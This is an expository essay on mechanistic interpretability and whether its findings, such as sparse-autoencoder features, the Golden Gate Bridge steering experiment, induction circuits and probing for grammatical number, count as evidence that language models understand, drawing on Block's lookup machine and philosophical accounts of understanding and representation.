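# Interactions between features inside language models as evidence about machine understanding

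## What can be seen inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until these probabilities fit well with a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. A second round of training then turns the result into a usable assistant. No programmer writes down how the network should arrive at an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards by examining the numbers a model computes between prompt and answer, and by altering some of them to see what changes. Their findings are now part of a dispute about whether such a system understands anything or only produces text that looks as if it did.

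Sceptics hold that language models match surface patterns. In the simplest version of this view, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe and reject in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a model is an enormous tally of word sequences. It records how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a" in the training text and reproduces the proportions. Such a model would resemble a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which keeps up a conversation by looking up stored replies. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that the literal version is false, since models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. More careful sceptics accept that models produce new text but hold that they do well only on cases that resemble their training examples, which would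 explain why a trivial rewording of a task sometimes makes them perform much worse. Beckmann and Queloz argue instead that models form internal structures for entities, facts and sometimes general principles, and that these structures bear comparison with human understanding, even though cruder mechanisms work alongside them.

Leading language models have matched or exceeded human scores on benchmarks in graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, as Millière and Buckner report, but scores alone don't show how the models succeed. Two models with identical outputs may use quite different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for looking inside models. The training objective doesn't show how they succeed either, because it determines which outputs are rewarded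 but not which computations develop to produce them. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a model only predicts tokens because training rewards next-token prediction.

### From a prompt to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which apply the same operations to every token of the prompt. For example, if the last word of "They drove over the Golden Gate Bridge" is a single token, a lookup table first converts it into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. At this stage the vector carries no context except the token's position, so it is much the same whether "Bridge" means a suspension bridge, a card game or a dental bridge.

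From here on the vector works as a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so whatever one layer writes stays available to all later ones unless something cancels it. A transformer block contains two such layers, one of attention and one that goes by the name of multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If h is the stream when it enters a block, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the block computes

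h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on. GPT-3, a model from 2020, repeats this 96 times. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Information moves from one token to another only through attention. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. In the stream for "Bridge", a head multiplies the current vector by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at each position so far by a second matrix to get keys and by a third to get values. The dot product of the query with each key gives that position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the "Bridge" stream. A head whose query matches the keys of "Golden" and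 "Gate" will carry information about those words forward to "Bridge". Elhage and colleagues stress that the query and key matrices determine where information comes from, separately from the value and output matrices, which determine what gets copied.

An MLP layer works on each token's stream separately. It expands the vector, typically to four times as many numbers, applies a non-linear function to each number, and projects the result back down. The numbers in the expanded list are usually called the model's neurons. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron contributes only when its combined input passes a threshold. According to Beckmann and Queloz, MLP layers combine what attention has gathered ("Golden Gate" with "Bridge") and add associated information, such as the city.

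After the last block, a matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Elhage and colleagues observe that a transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one. At best, it approximates the frequencies of word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack", which makes it the purest form of the word-counting machine that sceptics describe. A single attention layer adds patterns of the type "A, then somewhat later B, so probably C". The architecture can therefore support both surface statistics and much else, and which of the two a trained model relies on for a given task has to be tested.

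### Features, neurons and superposition

A human reader cannot interpret the numbers in a stream directly. One obvious approach is to study neurons one at a time and see which texts activate each one. This sometimes works, but a neuron in a language model more often responds to several things with no evident connection, a property researchers call polysemanticity.

Researchers usually look inside a language model for directions that correspond to features, which are properties or entities that the model encodes. An activation is the list of numbers that some part of the model computes for a given input, and it can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Each feature is assumed to correspond to a direction φ in that space, and the dot product φ·h measures how strongly the feature is present in activation h. An activation can be a sum of several directions,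 each with its own strength, so several features can be present at once. For example, a description of the Matterhorn might score highly on "tall", "symmetric" and "peak". Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found encodings that need several dimensions or a curved shape.

Treating features as directions may also explain why neurons are so hard to read. If a model had to keep its features at right angles to each other, it could store only as many as it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it stores many more by letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks can do this. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often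 active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, but when each feature was rarely active, it stored more than two.

Five features can be represented in two dimensions by directions of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, the readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the other two are −0.81. A bias followed by ReLU can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, they partly cancel, so each has a reading of 0.19 and is set to zero by the same step. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent from the input, has a reading of 0.62 and remains. Errors of this kind are called interference. They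 do little harm if the features seldom occur together, and most features seldom do in text. For example, a passage about the Eiffel Tower rarely mentions quantum physics. Having more dimensions also reduces interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

In such an arrangement, each neuron helps encode many features, which would explain why neurons respond to odd mixtures of things. Researchers still dispute whether large language models work this way.

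Researchers who accept the hypothesis need a tool to pull the overlapping directions apart, and the most common one is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a very large dictionary. Given an activation x, it computes a strength for each entry i in the dictionary,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ, plus a constant:

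x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Training minimises the squared error between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation from a small number of entries. No one specifies the concepts in advance. People or other language models label each entry later by reading the texts on which it is most active.

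### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known application of this method is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million dictionary entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any token. The reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the dictionaries may miss up to 35 per cent. About two thirds of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Most entries did not simply duplicate individual neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent of entries had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

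One feature in the largest dictionary was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched that label for about a thousand of the feature's activations, and the text behind strong activations matched it well. They also tested the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. In each language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. A count of English word sequences would not show these responses to other languages and pictures.

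The label "Golden Gate Bridge feature" fits weak activations less well than strong ones. Weak activations also occur on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* offers several possible reasons, including interference and imperfections in the autoencoder. A set of reading notes, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge, so a name taken from the strongest examples can give false confidence. The objection is fair, but the label does describe the strongest activations, which are also where a feature most influences the output.

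Templeton and colleagues then tested that influence by fixing the feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered questions. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model replied that it was an AI and had none. With the feature amplified, the reply began "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic briefly let the public talk to the altered model, and its answers drifted back to the bridge whatever the topic. The researchers had chosen the feature's label only by looking at which inputs activate it, so its matching effect on outputs is independent evidence for the label. However, the feature never reaches ten times its normal maximum without intervention, so the experiment gives less evidence about how it affects answers at ordinary strength.

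### Reading an activation and changing one

The rest of the evidence depends on several techniques, including amplifying a feature, and they do not all support the same conclusions. The weakest is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, because some information in an activation may have no effect on later layers. A powerful enough probe may even compute the answer itself from unrelated clues. Researchers guard against this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is little evidence about the model.

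Causal evidence requires an intervention, in which researchers deliberately change an internal state and then observe the output. In ablation, they remove part of that state, for instance by setting a component's activation to zero or to its average value, or by subtracting the part of an activation that lies along a probe's direction. If performance drops, the model was relying on what was removed. Millière and Buckner cite a case in which erasing information about grammatical number impaired a model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. If performance holds steady, the result is harder to interpret, because models often have more than one route to an answer and a second route may have taken over.

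Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Suppose a model has to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of" and, separately, the same sentence about the Brooklyn Bridge. The researcher records the activation at some layer and token in the first run and inserts it at the same place in the second. If the answer moves from New York towards San Francisco, that activation carries information about the bridge which later layers use. The size of the effect is the difference

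M(normal run) − M(patched run),

where M is some measure of the output, such as the gap between the logits of the two city names. Patching has an advantage over deletion in that the inserted numbers come from a real computation, so the result says something about content as well as importance. By repeating the procedure across layers and tokens, a researcher can find where in the model the relevant information sits.

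Finally, steering adds or amplifies a direction, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. It also gives causal evidence, subject to the earlier caveat about unnatural strengths.

### Circuits

A single feature or head seldom explains a model's answer, so researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a task or part of one. Barez and colleagues define a circuit formally as a subgraph of the model's computation. The nodes are attention heads, MLP layers or features, and the edges are the paths along which information flows between them. Researchers test whether a proposed circuit is necessary for a behaviour by ablating it and checking that the behaviour degrades, and whether it is sufficient by disabling everything else and checking that the behaviour survives.

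The standard small example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in their 2021 study of transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, the circuit predicts C, which neither of its two attention heads could do alone. The head in the first layer copies information about each token into the representation of the next token, so the representation of C includes information about the preceding B. At the second B, the head in the second layer forms a query that matches this information, attends to C and raises C's probability.

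The circuit uses more than word counts, since it can work even if B and C were never next to each other in the training text. But it computes a rule for continuing repeated sequences, which few people would call understanding. So finding a model's mechanism for a task cannot settle the dispute, which also depends on what the mechanism does and what people think understanding requires.

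## What would understanding have to be for a circuit to count as evidence of it?

A teacher can judge whether a pupil understands fractions by looking at the pupil's answers to some problems, without examining the pupil's brain. If good answers were also enough to show that a language model understands, research on circuits would be irrelevant to whether it does. The best-known argument that inner workings matter is based on a conversation machine that Ned Block imagined.

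### The machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block attacks a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. The definition counts a system as intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than some other system.

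English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types sentence A, a machine searches this list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. It can reply sensibly for an hour whatever the interrogator types, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun as a reply at that point in that conversation.

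No one could build this machine. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe, assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour. He argues that this doesn't matter because the definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. He also doesn't think a system must work as people do. Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent, because his argument excludes only one way of producing the behaviour. He says the lookup machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, but admits he cannot say much about what this richness is.

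Block therefore gives a reason to look inside a system but hardly any guidance on what to look for. His argument allows that some other program could be intelligent, whereas Searle's Chinese Room argument, in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), is directed at computer programs in general.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. But even someone who thinks only behaviour matters has a reason to study mechanisms, since nobody can test a model on every prompt and knowing the mechanism helps predict its behaviour on the rest. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit a rule about ears (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs) and a rule about pupils (slit for cats, round for dogs) equally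 well. The rules disagree about a dog with pointy ears, but the test pictures may not include one. Budding credits a network with tacit knowledge of a rule only if the rule describes a causal structure inside the network that guides its behaviour.

The full lookup table is too large to be a serious hypothesis about any real model. Block also mentions a more practical hybrid, which combines a fairly small store of conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father". This hybrid is much closer to what careful sceptics suspect language models do.

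### What the training objective leaves open

The redescription fallacy is the assumption that next-token training already settles what a model does, so there is no need to look inside it. Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in this reasoning. First, next-token prediction is only part of the objective for chatbots, which developers train further on example conversations and on people's rankings of their replies. Second, the objective does not completely describe the system it shaped. Given "48 + 27 =", a network can reduce its prediction error equally well by recalling a stored answer or by adding the numbers.

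Predicting text well doesn't show that a system understands the world either, even if a system that understood the world would predict text well. Budding describes a vision model that labelled photographs of horses correctly because every horse photograph in its training data carried a watermark. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the model's score didn't reveal the problem.

### Four accounts of understanding

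Most recent philosophical work on understanding is about understanding a subject or why something happened, and deals less with understanding words. It usually starts by contrasting understanding with knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains that a person can know that it is raining while knowing very little else about rain, but that understanding seems to require seeing how things fit together. Philosophers disagree about what that involves, and their disagreement affects what a researcher should look for in a model.

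A medical case makes the differences easier to see. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her right ribs, and a model recommends asking whether she has trouble with her vision. The question is a good one because her symptoms suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that can also disturb vision. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a doctor who has to decide whether to trust such a model will end up asking the questions that philosophers ask about understanding.

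Jonathan Kvanvig holds that to understand is to grasp "explanatory and conceptual connections" between pieces of information about a subject. Stephen Grimm takes a related view in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, where he describes understanding as grasping what makes the difference between how things turned out and how they could have turned out. In later work he compares what we grasp to a map of dependencies, in which a change at one point leads to changes elsewhere. Someone who accepts this account would look for links between a model's features for, say, a disease, its symptoms and its treatment, and would check whether changing one feature changes the others appropriately. The model's answers to related questions should also agree with one another.

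**Abilities.** A person can accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, and still have little idea how the reason supports the conclusion. Alison Hills argues that understanding requires "cognitive control" of this relationship, including the ability to draw inferences from it. Henk de Regt also ties understanding to what a person can do with it, such as apply it to new cases. He considers the feeling of understanding neither necessary nor sufficient, so on his view a model would not need an "aha" experience. A researcher who accepts this account would test the model on cases with altered details, for example by asking what it would recommend if the patient were not pregnant, and would check whether the mechanism behind its original answer also produces the new one.

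Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how*, objects that ordinary knowledge involves the same kind of abilities. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, a driver must be able to notice when it is green. If Sullivan is right, a model's correct response to an altered prompt may show only that it tracks facts. The response is better evidence of understanding when it depends on a relationship between facts, such as which symptom a disease would explain.

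**Unification.** For Michael Friedman, science increases understanding by reducing the number of separate facts that people have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher expressed a similar idea in terms of arguments, saying that a good theory uses the same few patterns of reasoning to derive many different conclusions. The corresponding evidence inside a model would be one mechanism that handles many cases, including cases absent from the training data, rather than a separate stored answer for each. A model that had memorised a thousand case reports would do badly by this standard even if it answered every question about them correctly.

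Grimm's *Understanding as knowledge of causes* describes a traditional view in which people move from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why by learning its causes. James Woodward connects causes with what would happen under an intervention. For example, a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but holding the needle still will not prevent the storm. Michael Strevens thinks that good explanations include only the factors that make a difference to an outcome. On an account like these, the doctor should ask whether the model's answers change as the patient's condition would if someone intervened on the disease.

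When researchers suppress a feature and a model's answer changes, they learn that the feature helps cause the answer, but not that the model has any information about causes in the world. For example, a feature for preeclampsia could lead a model to recommend a question about vision even if the model represents the disease only as something that tends to appear in the same texts as the symptoms.

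A finding can also matter much more on one account of understanding than on another. A general circuit for addition is what Friedman and Kitcher would look for, but nothing causes two and two to make four, so the circuit is irrelevant to an account based only on causes. Grimm and others avoid this restriction by treating causation as one of several kinds of dependence.

### Three varieties in a language model

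Beckmann and Queloz begin with the connections account and ask which structures in a model could make the connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding and tie each to a type of structure.

Conceptual understanding depends on features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, does some of what a concept does, because it lets the model treat different descriptions as being about the same thing.

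State-of-the-world understanding depends on links between features. These links encode facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with an idealised MLP layer, where a single large weight between a neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge and a neuron for being in San Francisco would store the fact that the bridge is in the city. In real models, features seldom correspond to single neurons, so the layer has to map the direction representing one feature to the direction representing another. The stored facts stay fixed once training ends. A model may also update its internal state as it processes text, such as by tracking the position in a board game, which Beckmann and Queloz call the dynamic form of state-of-the-world understanding.

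Beckmann and Queloz hold that principled understanding depends on circuits that carry out a general rule. The induction circuit does not qualify, they say, because it connects no facts. Their main example is a small network trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It first memorised the sums in its training data and later developed a compact circuit that also solved new ones. They argue that this circuit meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it relies on facts of geometry, brings many sums under one principle and gives correct answers outside the training data.

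The middle variety is the hardest to accept as understanding. A stored link between the bridge and San Francisco looks like the isolated information that philosophers contrast with understanding. Bradford Skow gives the example of someone who knows that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid, but not how acid turns it red. Skow denies that this person understands why the paper turned red. Others reply that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding, since people understand why their eyes water when they chop onions without knowing the chemistry. Even on the more generous view, one stored fact supports only a little understanding. The evidence is better when a model combines many linked facts to answer a question it couldn't answer from any one of them.

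### From structure to understanding

Finding one of these structures in a model is weak evidence that the model understands, unless the rest of the model uses the structure. A printed map of Manhattan has a structure that matches the streets, but no one thinks the map understands Manhattan. The philosopher John Greco calls such a map a vehicle of understanding, something through which a mind can grasp the layout of the city. The map also doesn't use its own structure to plan a route or notice that a street is closed.

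Sometimes the structure researchers find may exist mainly in their analysis. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a climate model that has no variable for jet streams, the bands of fast wind high in the atmosphere. A classifier could still locate jet streams from the model's other variables, but this would not persuade anyone that the climate model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz also point out that any system that predicts data efficiently will tend to develop internal states that correlate with whatever produced the data. Such correlations are therefore expected in a good predictor, whether or not it understands anything.

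A pocket calculator is a harder case because it does use its structure. Its adding circuit is compact, relies on true facts of arithmetic and works for every pair of numbers that fits on the display. The calculator also seems to meet the conditions that Beckmann and Queloz apply to the small network, yet few people would say that it understands addition.

One could reply that engineers put the rule into the calculator, whereas the network learned it during training. Block similarly holds that his lookup machine only repeats its programmers' thoughts, but he allows that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and problem solving would have an intelligence of its own. But a calculator and a network could have identical circuits, and then only their histories would determine which of them understood. Philosophers disagree about whether history matters in this way. Kvanvig imagines a reader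 whose dyslexia happens to turn every falsehood in a bad history book into a truth, and he accepts that this reader could come to understand the period. Others, including Duncan Pritchard, think that such a lucky accident rules out understanding.

A better reply is that the calculator and the small network both have part of what people mean by understanding addition. Neither can use a sum to notice that a restaurant bill is wrong, or explain why the order of the numbers makes no difference. Hills and de Regt emphasise these abilities. A circuit for a narrow task can then be evidence of one component of understanding, and how much more of it a model has depends on what else is connected to that circuit.

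Inferring understanding from structure requires a further premise that grasping a connection means having an internal structure that matches it and using that structure to get things right across a wide range of cases. Queloz and Beckmann adopt a version of this premise when they base understanding on "sound circuitry", their term for mechanisms that mirror the structure of a task's domain and reliably exploit that match. People who think understanding requires conscious experience will reject the premise. Those who agree with Linda Zagzebski, who connects understanding with being able to state one's reasons, may reject it too. For anyone who accepts the premise, whether a model understands something becomes partly an empirical question.

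### Weighing a finding against a rival

A finding can fit the hypothesis that a model understands and still be useless as evidence for it, because it fits other explanations just as well. It supports understanding over a rival only if it is more probable on the hypothesis of understanding than on the rival. Let U stand for understanding, R for the rival and E for the finding. Bayes' theorem then gives

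odds of U against R after E = odds before E × P(E | U) / P(E | R).

The finding favours understanding if the last fraction is above one, and the rival if the fraction is below one. If the fraction is one, the finding makes no difference, even if it looks impressive.

The comparison means little without a specific rival explanation, and three recur in debates about language models. The first is lookup, in which the model retrieves an answer from an exact or close match in its training data. The second is word statistics, in which words in the prompt raise the probability of words in the answer without any intermediate step that represents what the text is about. The third is a collection of heuristics, simple rules that each work for a limited range of cases and together cover most of the familiar ones.

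The medical case shows why the choice of rival explanation matters. The probabilities below are invented. Suppose a researcher starts by treating understanding, word statistics and a patchwork of heuristics as equally likely explanations of the model's behavior. The model then suggests asking about vision. That is likely if the model understands the case, but it is also fairly likely if the model relies on word statistics, because "pregnant" and "blood pressure" often appear near "vision" in medical texts.

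The researcher next traces which features activate which others. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the path should run directly from the words of the prompt to the answer if the model relies on word statistics, and through a feature for preeclampsia if it understands the case.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Probability of a good answer | Probability of a path through the disease, given a good answer | Probability after both findings |
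|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Word statistics | 33% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Patchwork of heuristics | 33% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 45% |

A model that understands is eight times as likely to show this path as one that relies on word statistics, and together the two findings nearly rule out word statistics as the explanation. But they barely help distinguish understanding from a patchwork of heuristics. A model could have one rule of thumb that leads from the symptoms to preeclampsia and another that leads from preeclampsia to trouble with vision, and its path would also run through preeclampsia. A researcher who compared understanding only with word statistics would see strong evidence for understanding, and could easily miss that the findings support the heuristics explanation almost as strongly.

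To tell these two apart, the researcher needs a case where they predict different answers. The prompt could state that the woman had the same symptoms a year before she became pregnant. Preeclampsia cannot begin before a pregnancy, so it cannot explain symptoms that old, but a rule based on the list of symptoms would still suggest it. If the chance of a correct answer is 0.8 when the model understands and 0.2 under either rival explanation, a correct answer raises the probability of understanding from 51 to 81 per cent.

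In real cases, nobody knows the true probabilities, and researchers can reasonably disagree about them. A model may also combine mechanisms, in which case the mixture has to be a separate hypothesis. Queloz and Beckmann warn that finding a heuristic does not prove that a model lacks understanding, because several imprecise mechanisms can correct one another and be reliable together. The rival hypothesis to understanding is therefore a patchwork that fails outside its familiar range, since a model that uses one simple rule may also have something better.

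## When does an internal state mean something, and not just correlate with it?

When a researcher reports that a model got from symptoms to a question about vision by way of preeclampsia, they assume that one of the model's internal states is about preeclampsia. Being about the disease requires more than being active whenever a text describes it. Smoke correlates with fire, but it isn't a claim about fire that could be false.

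People in machine learning often call any activation between input and output a "representation", but philosophers usually require more. On the view Millière and Buckner set out, a state represents X if it carries information about X, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong about X. For example, a car's fuel gauge represents the fuel level because its needle moves with that level, drivers rely on it, and it can show a full tank when the tank is empty.

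A link between two internal states can encode the fact that preeclampsia affects vision only if one state stands for preeclampsia and the other for vision. The dispute about understanding therefore depends on whether such states mean something or only correlate with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers use "feature" both for a direction inside the model and for the property it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the direction the vehicle and the property the content. An experiment can locate a vehicle precisely without establishing its content.

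### Finding grammatical number and erasing it

Subject-verb agreement is a good test case for the three conditions because the right answers are undisputed. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", would get this wrong.

To test for information, researchers train a probe to predict from an activation h whether the subject is singular or plural. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns each condition into a test of this kind and measures the information as

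I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where Z is the subject's number, H(Z) is the uncertainty about it beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. If half of all subjects are plural, H(Z) is one bit. A probe that is right nine times out of ten, and always 90 per cent confident, leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The activation must then carry at least 0.53 bits, and a better probe might find more.

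Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, ran such probes on BERT, a 12-layer transformer from 2018 that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. They used Wikipedia sentences with the verb blanked out. In every layer, the activation at a noun removed nearly all uncertainty about the noun's number. At the blank, the probe recovered no information about number before the first layer and almost all of it by the middle layers.

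*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a model's activations contain as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, under a mild assumption (roughly, that different sentences produce different activations). By that measure, even a model that only scrambled its input in a reversible way would "encode" grammatical number. A simple probe that succeeds does at least show that the information is in a form later layers could easily read.

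To find out whether later layers do read the number, Lasri and colleagues erased it. They took the direction θ (scaled to length one) that their probe relied on and removed that part of the activation:

h′ = h − (θ·h)θ.

Then they trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the number. At the noun in layer 1, this meant removing 51 of the activation's 768 dimensions. Removing them lowered BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb form by 32 percentage points, while removing 51 random directions did not lower it.

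The same erasure at the noun had no effect from layer 9 onwards, even though the probes could still read the noun's number there almost perfectly. At the blank, erasure did almost no harm up to layer 8 but lowered performance by 29 points in layer 10 and 33 in layer 11. This suggests that BERT has passed the number from the noun to the blank by about layer 8, partly through other words in the sentence, and no longer uses the copy at the noun. For this task, the late noun state therefore meets the information condition but not the use condition.

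Erasure can mislead as well. Harding gives the example of "The man with the children", followed by a blank for "waves" or "wave". An intervention meant to remove number might also damage the model's record of which noun is the subject. The model would then do worse at agreement even if it didn't use number. Harding therefore requires an intervention to reduce the information about one property and leave all others unchanged. No experiment fully achieves this. The control with random directions shows that BERT tolerates the loss of 51 arbitrary dimensions, but not that the 51 chosen ones held only number. However, Lasri and colleagues found that directions learned from verbs could be erased at the noun without harm, and damage that specific is unlikely to be an accident.

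### When the model chooses the wrong verb

Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Its internal state may no longer encode the subject's number, or may encode it incorrectly as singular. Harding counts only the second case as misrepresentation. The proposed test is to change the state so that probes decode the correct number, without changing anything else, and check whether the model's choice of verb improves.

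In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already tried something similar on an LSTM, an older type of network that processes one word at a time and carries a running state forward. A probe on its upper layer read the correct grammatical number about 90 per cent of the time when the network chose the right verb, but only 62 per cent when it chose the wrong one. In one set of sentences that the network got wrong, each with a misleading noun between subject and verb, the probes did worse than chance just after that noun. If the information had been missing, they should have scored at about chance, so the lower score suggests that the state held the wrong number.

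They then paused the network just after it had read the subject, nudged its state towards one that the probe would classify as having the correct grammatical number, and let it continue. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the network had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", and the nudge reversed this. Accuracy on the whole test rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent, a gain of only three sentences out of 41. On a larger set of nonsense variants, with random words in the same grammatical slots, it rose less, from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent. The nudge would also have helped if the state had lacked the subject's number rather than encoded the wrong one, so the experiment is better evidence that the network uses this state than that the state misrepresents anything.

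### What is the state supposed to track?

A deeper difficulty is that testing more sentences wouldn't settle what a state represents. Suppose a state is active for plural subjects and occasionally for a singular subject with a plural noun nearby, as in "The key to the cabinets". It could represent a plural subject and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "a plural subject, or certain singular subjects near a plural noun" and never be wrong. The probe and erasure results fit both descriptions. Philosophers know this problem from the example of a frog whose neurons respond to flies and occasionally to bees. If the neurons represented whatever activates them, they would represent "fly or bee", and the frog could never make a mistake.

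Most naturalistic theories respond by appealing to a state's function, or what it is supposed to do. A heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned because hearts evolved to pump blood. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies the same reasoning to neurons in the visual cortex. Natural selection favoured these neurons for detecting edges, so that is their function, and they misrepresent when they fire without an edge. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that learning can supply functions too. Training adjusts a model's weights whenever it predicts the wrong verb, so a state that helps it predict verbs by following the subject's number will tend to survive. On this theory, the state is supposed to track the subject, and its response to "cabinets" is an error.

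I find this persuasive for number, with one reservation. In most sentences the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so training rewards a model for telling the two apart only in the minority where another noun comes between subject and verb. Millière and Buckner mention an experiment that removed even that minority. Models trained only on text where the verb directly followed its subject still got agreement right when many words separated them. Their training never favoured "subject" over "nearest noun", yet they behaved as if it had. If a state's content depends on its history of selection, it is hard to say whether the number state in such a model is supposed to track the number of the subject or of the nearest noun, although the model's behaviour suggests the subject.

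Some philosophers give more weight to what a state does now. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing; the system can exploit the information; doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing; and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Robust behaviour survives small changes in circumstances. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but a driver's behaviour has nothing to do with ink, so for the driver the map represents only streets.

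Yetman deliberately leaves error out of the four conditions for representation. A driver who keeps to Toronto's highways can get around with a map that shows everything else wrongly, and a driver who holds an accurate map upside down can get lost. Success therefore doesn't depend only on the map's accuracy. This seems right as an objection to Harding, who wants misrepresentation to explain a model's failures. But the example still relies on the map showing some streets correctly and others incorrectly, and Yetman's conditions don't explain that difference. Williams and colleagues also tie representation to causal role, but they keep function in the definition. They define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something and so drive appropriate behaviour.

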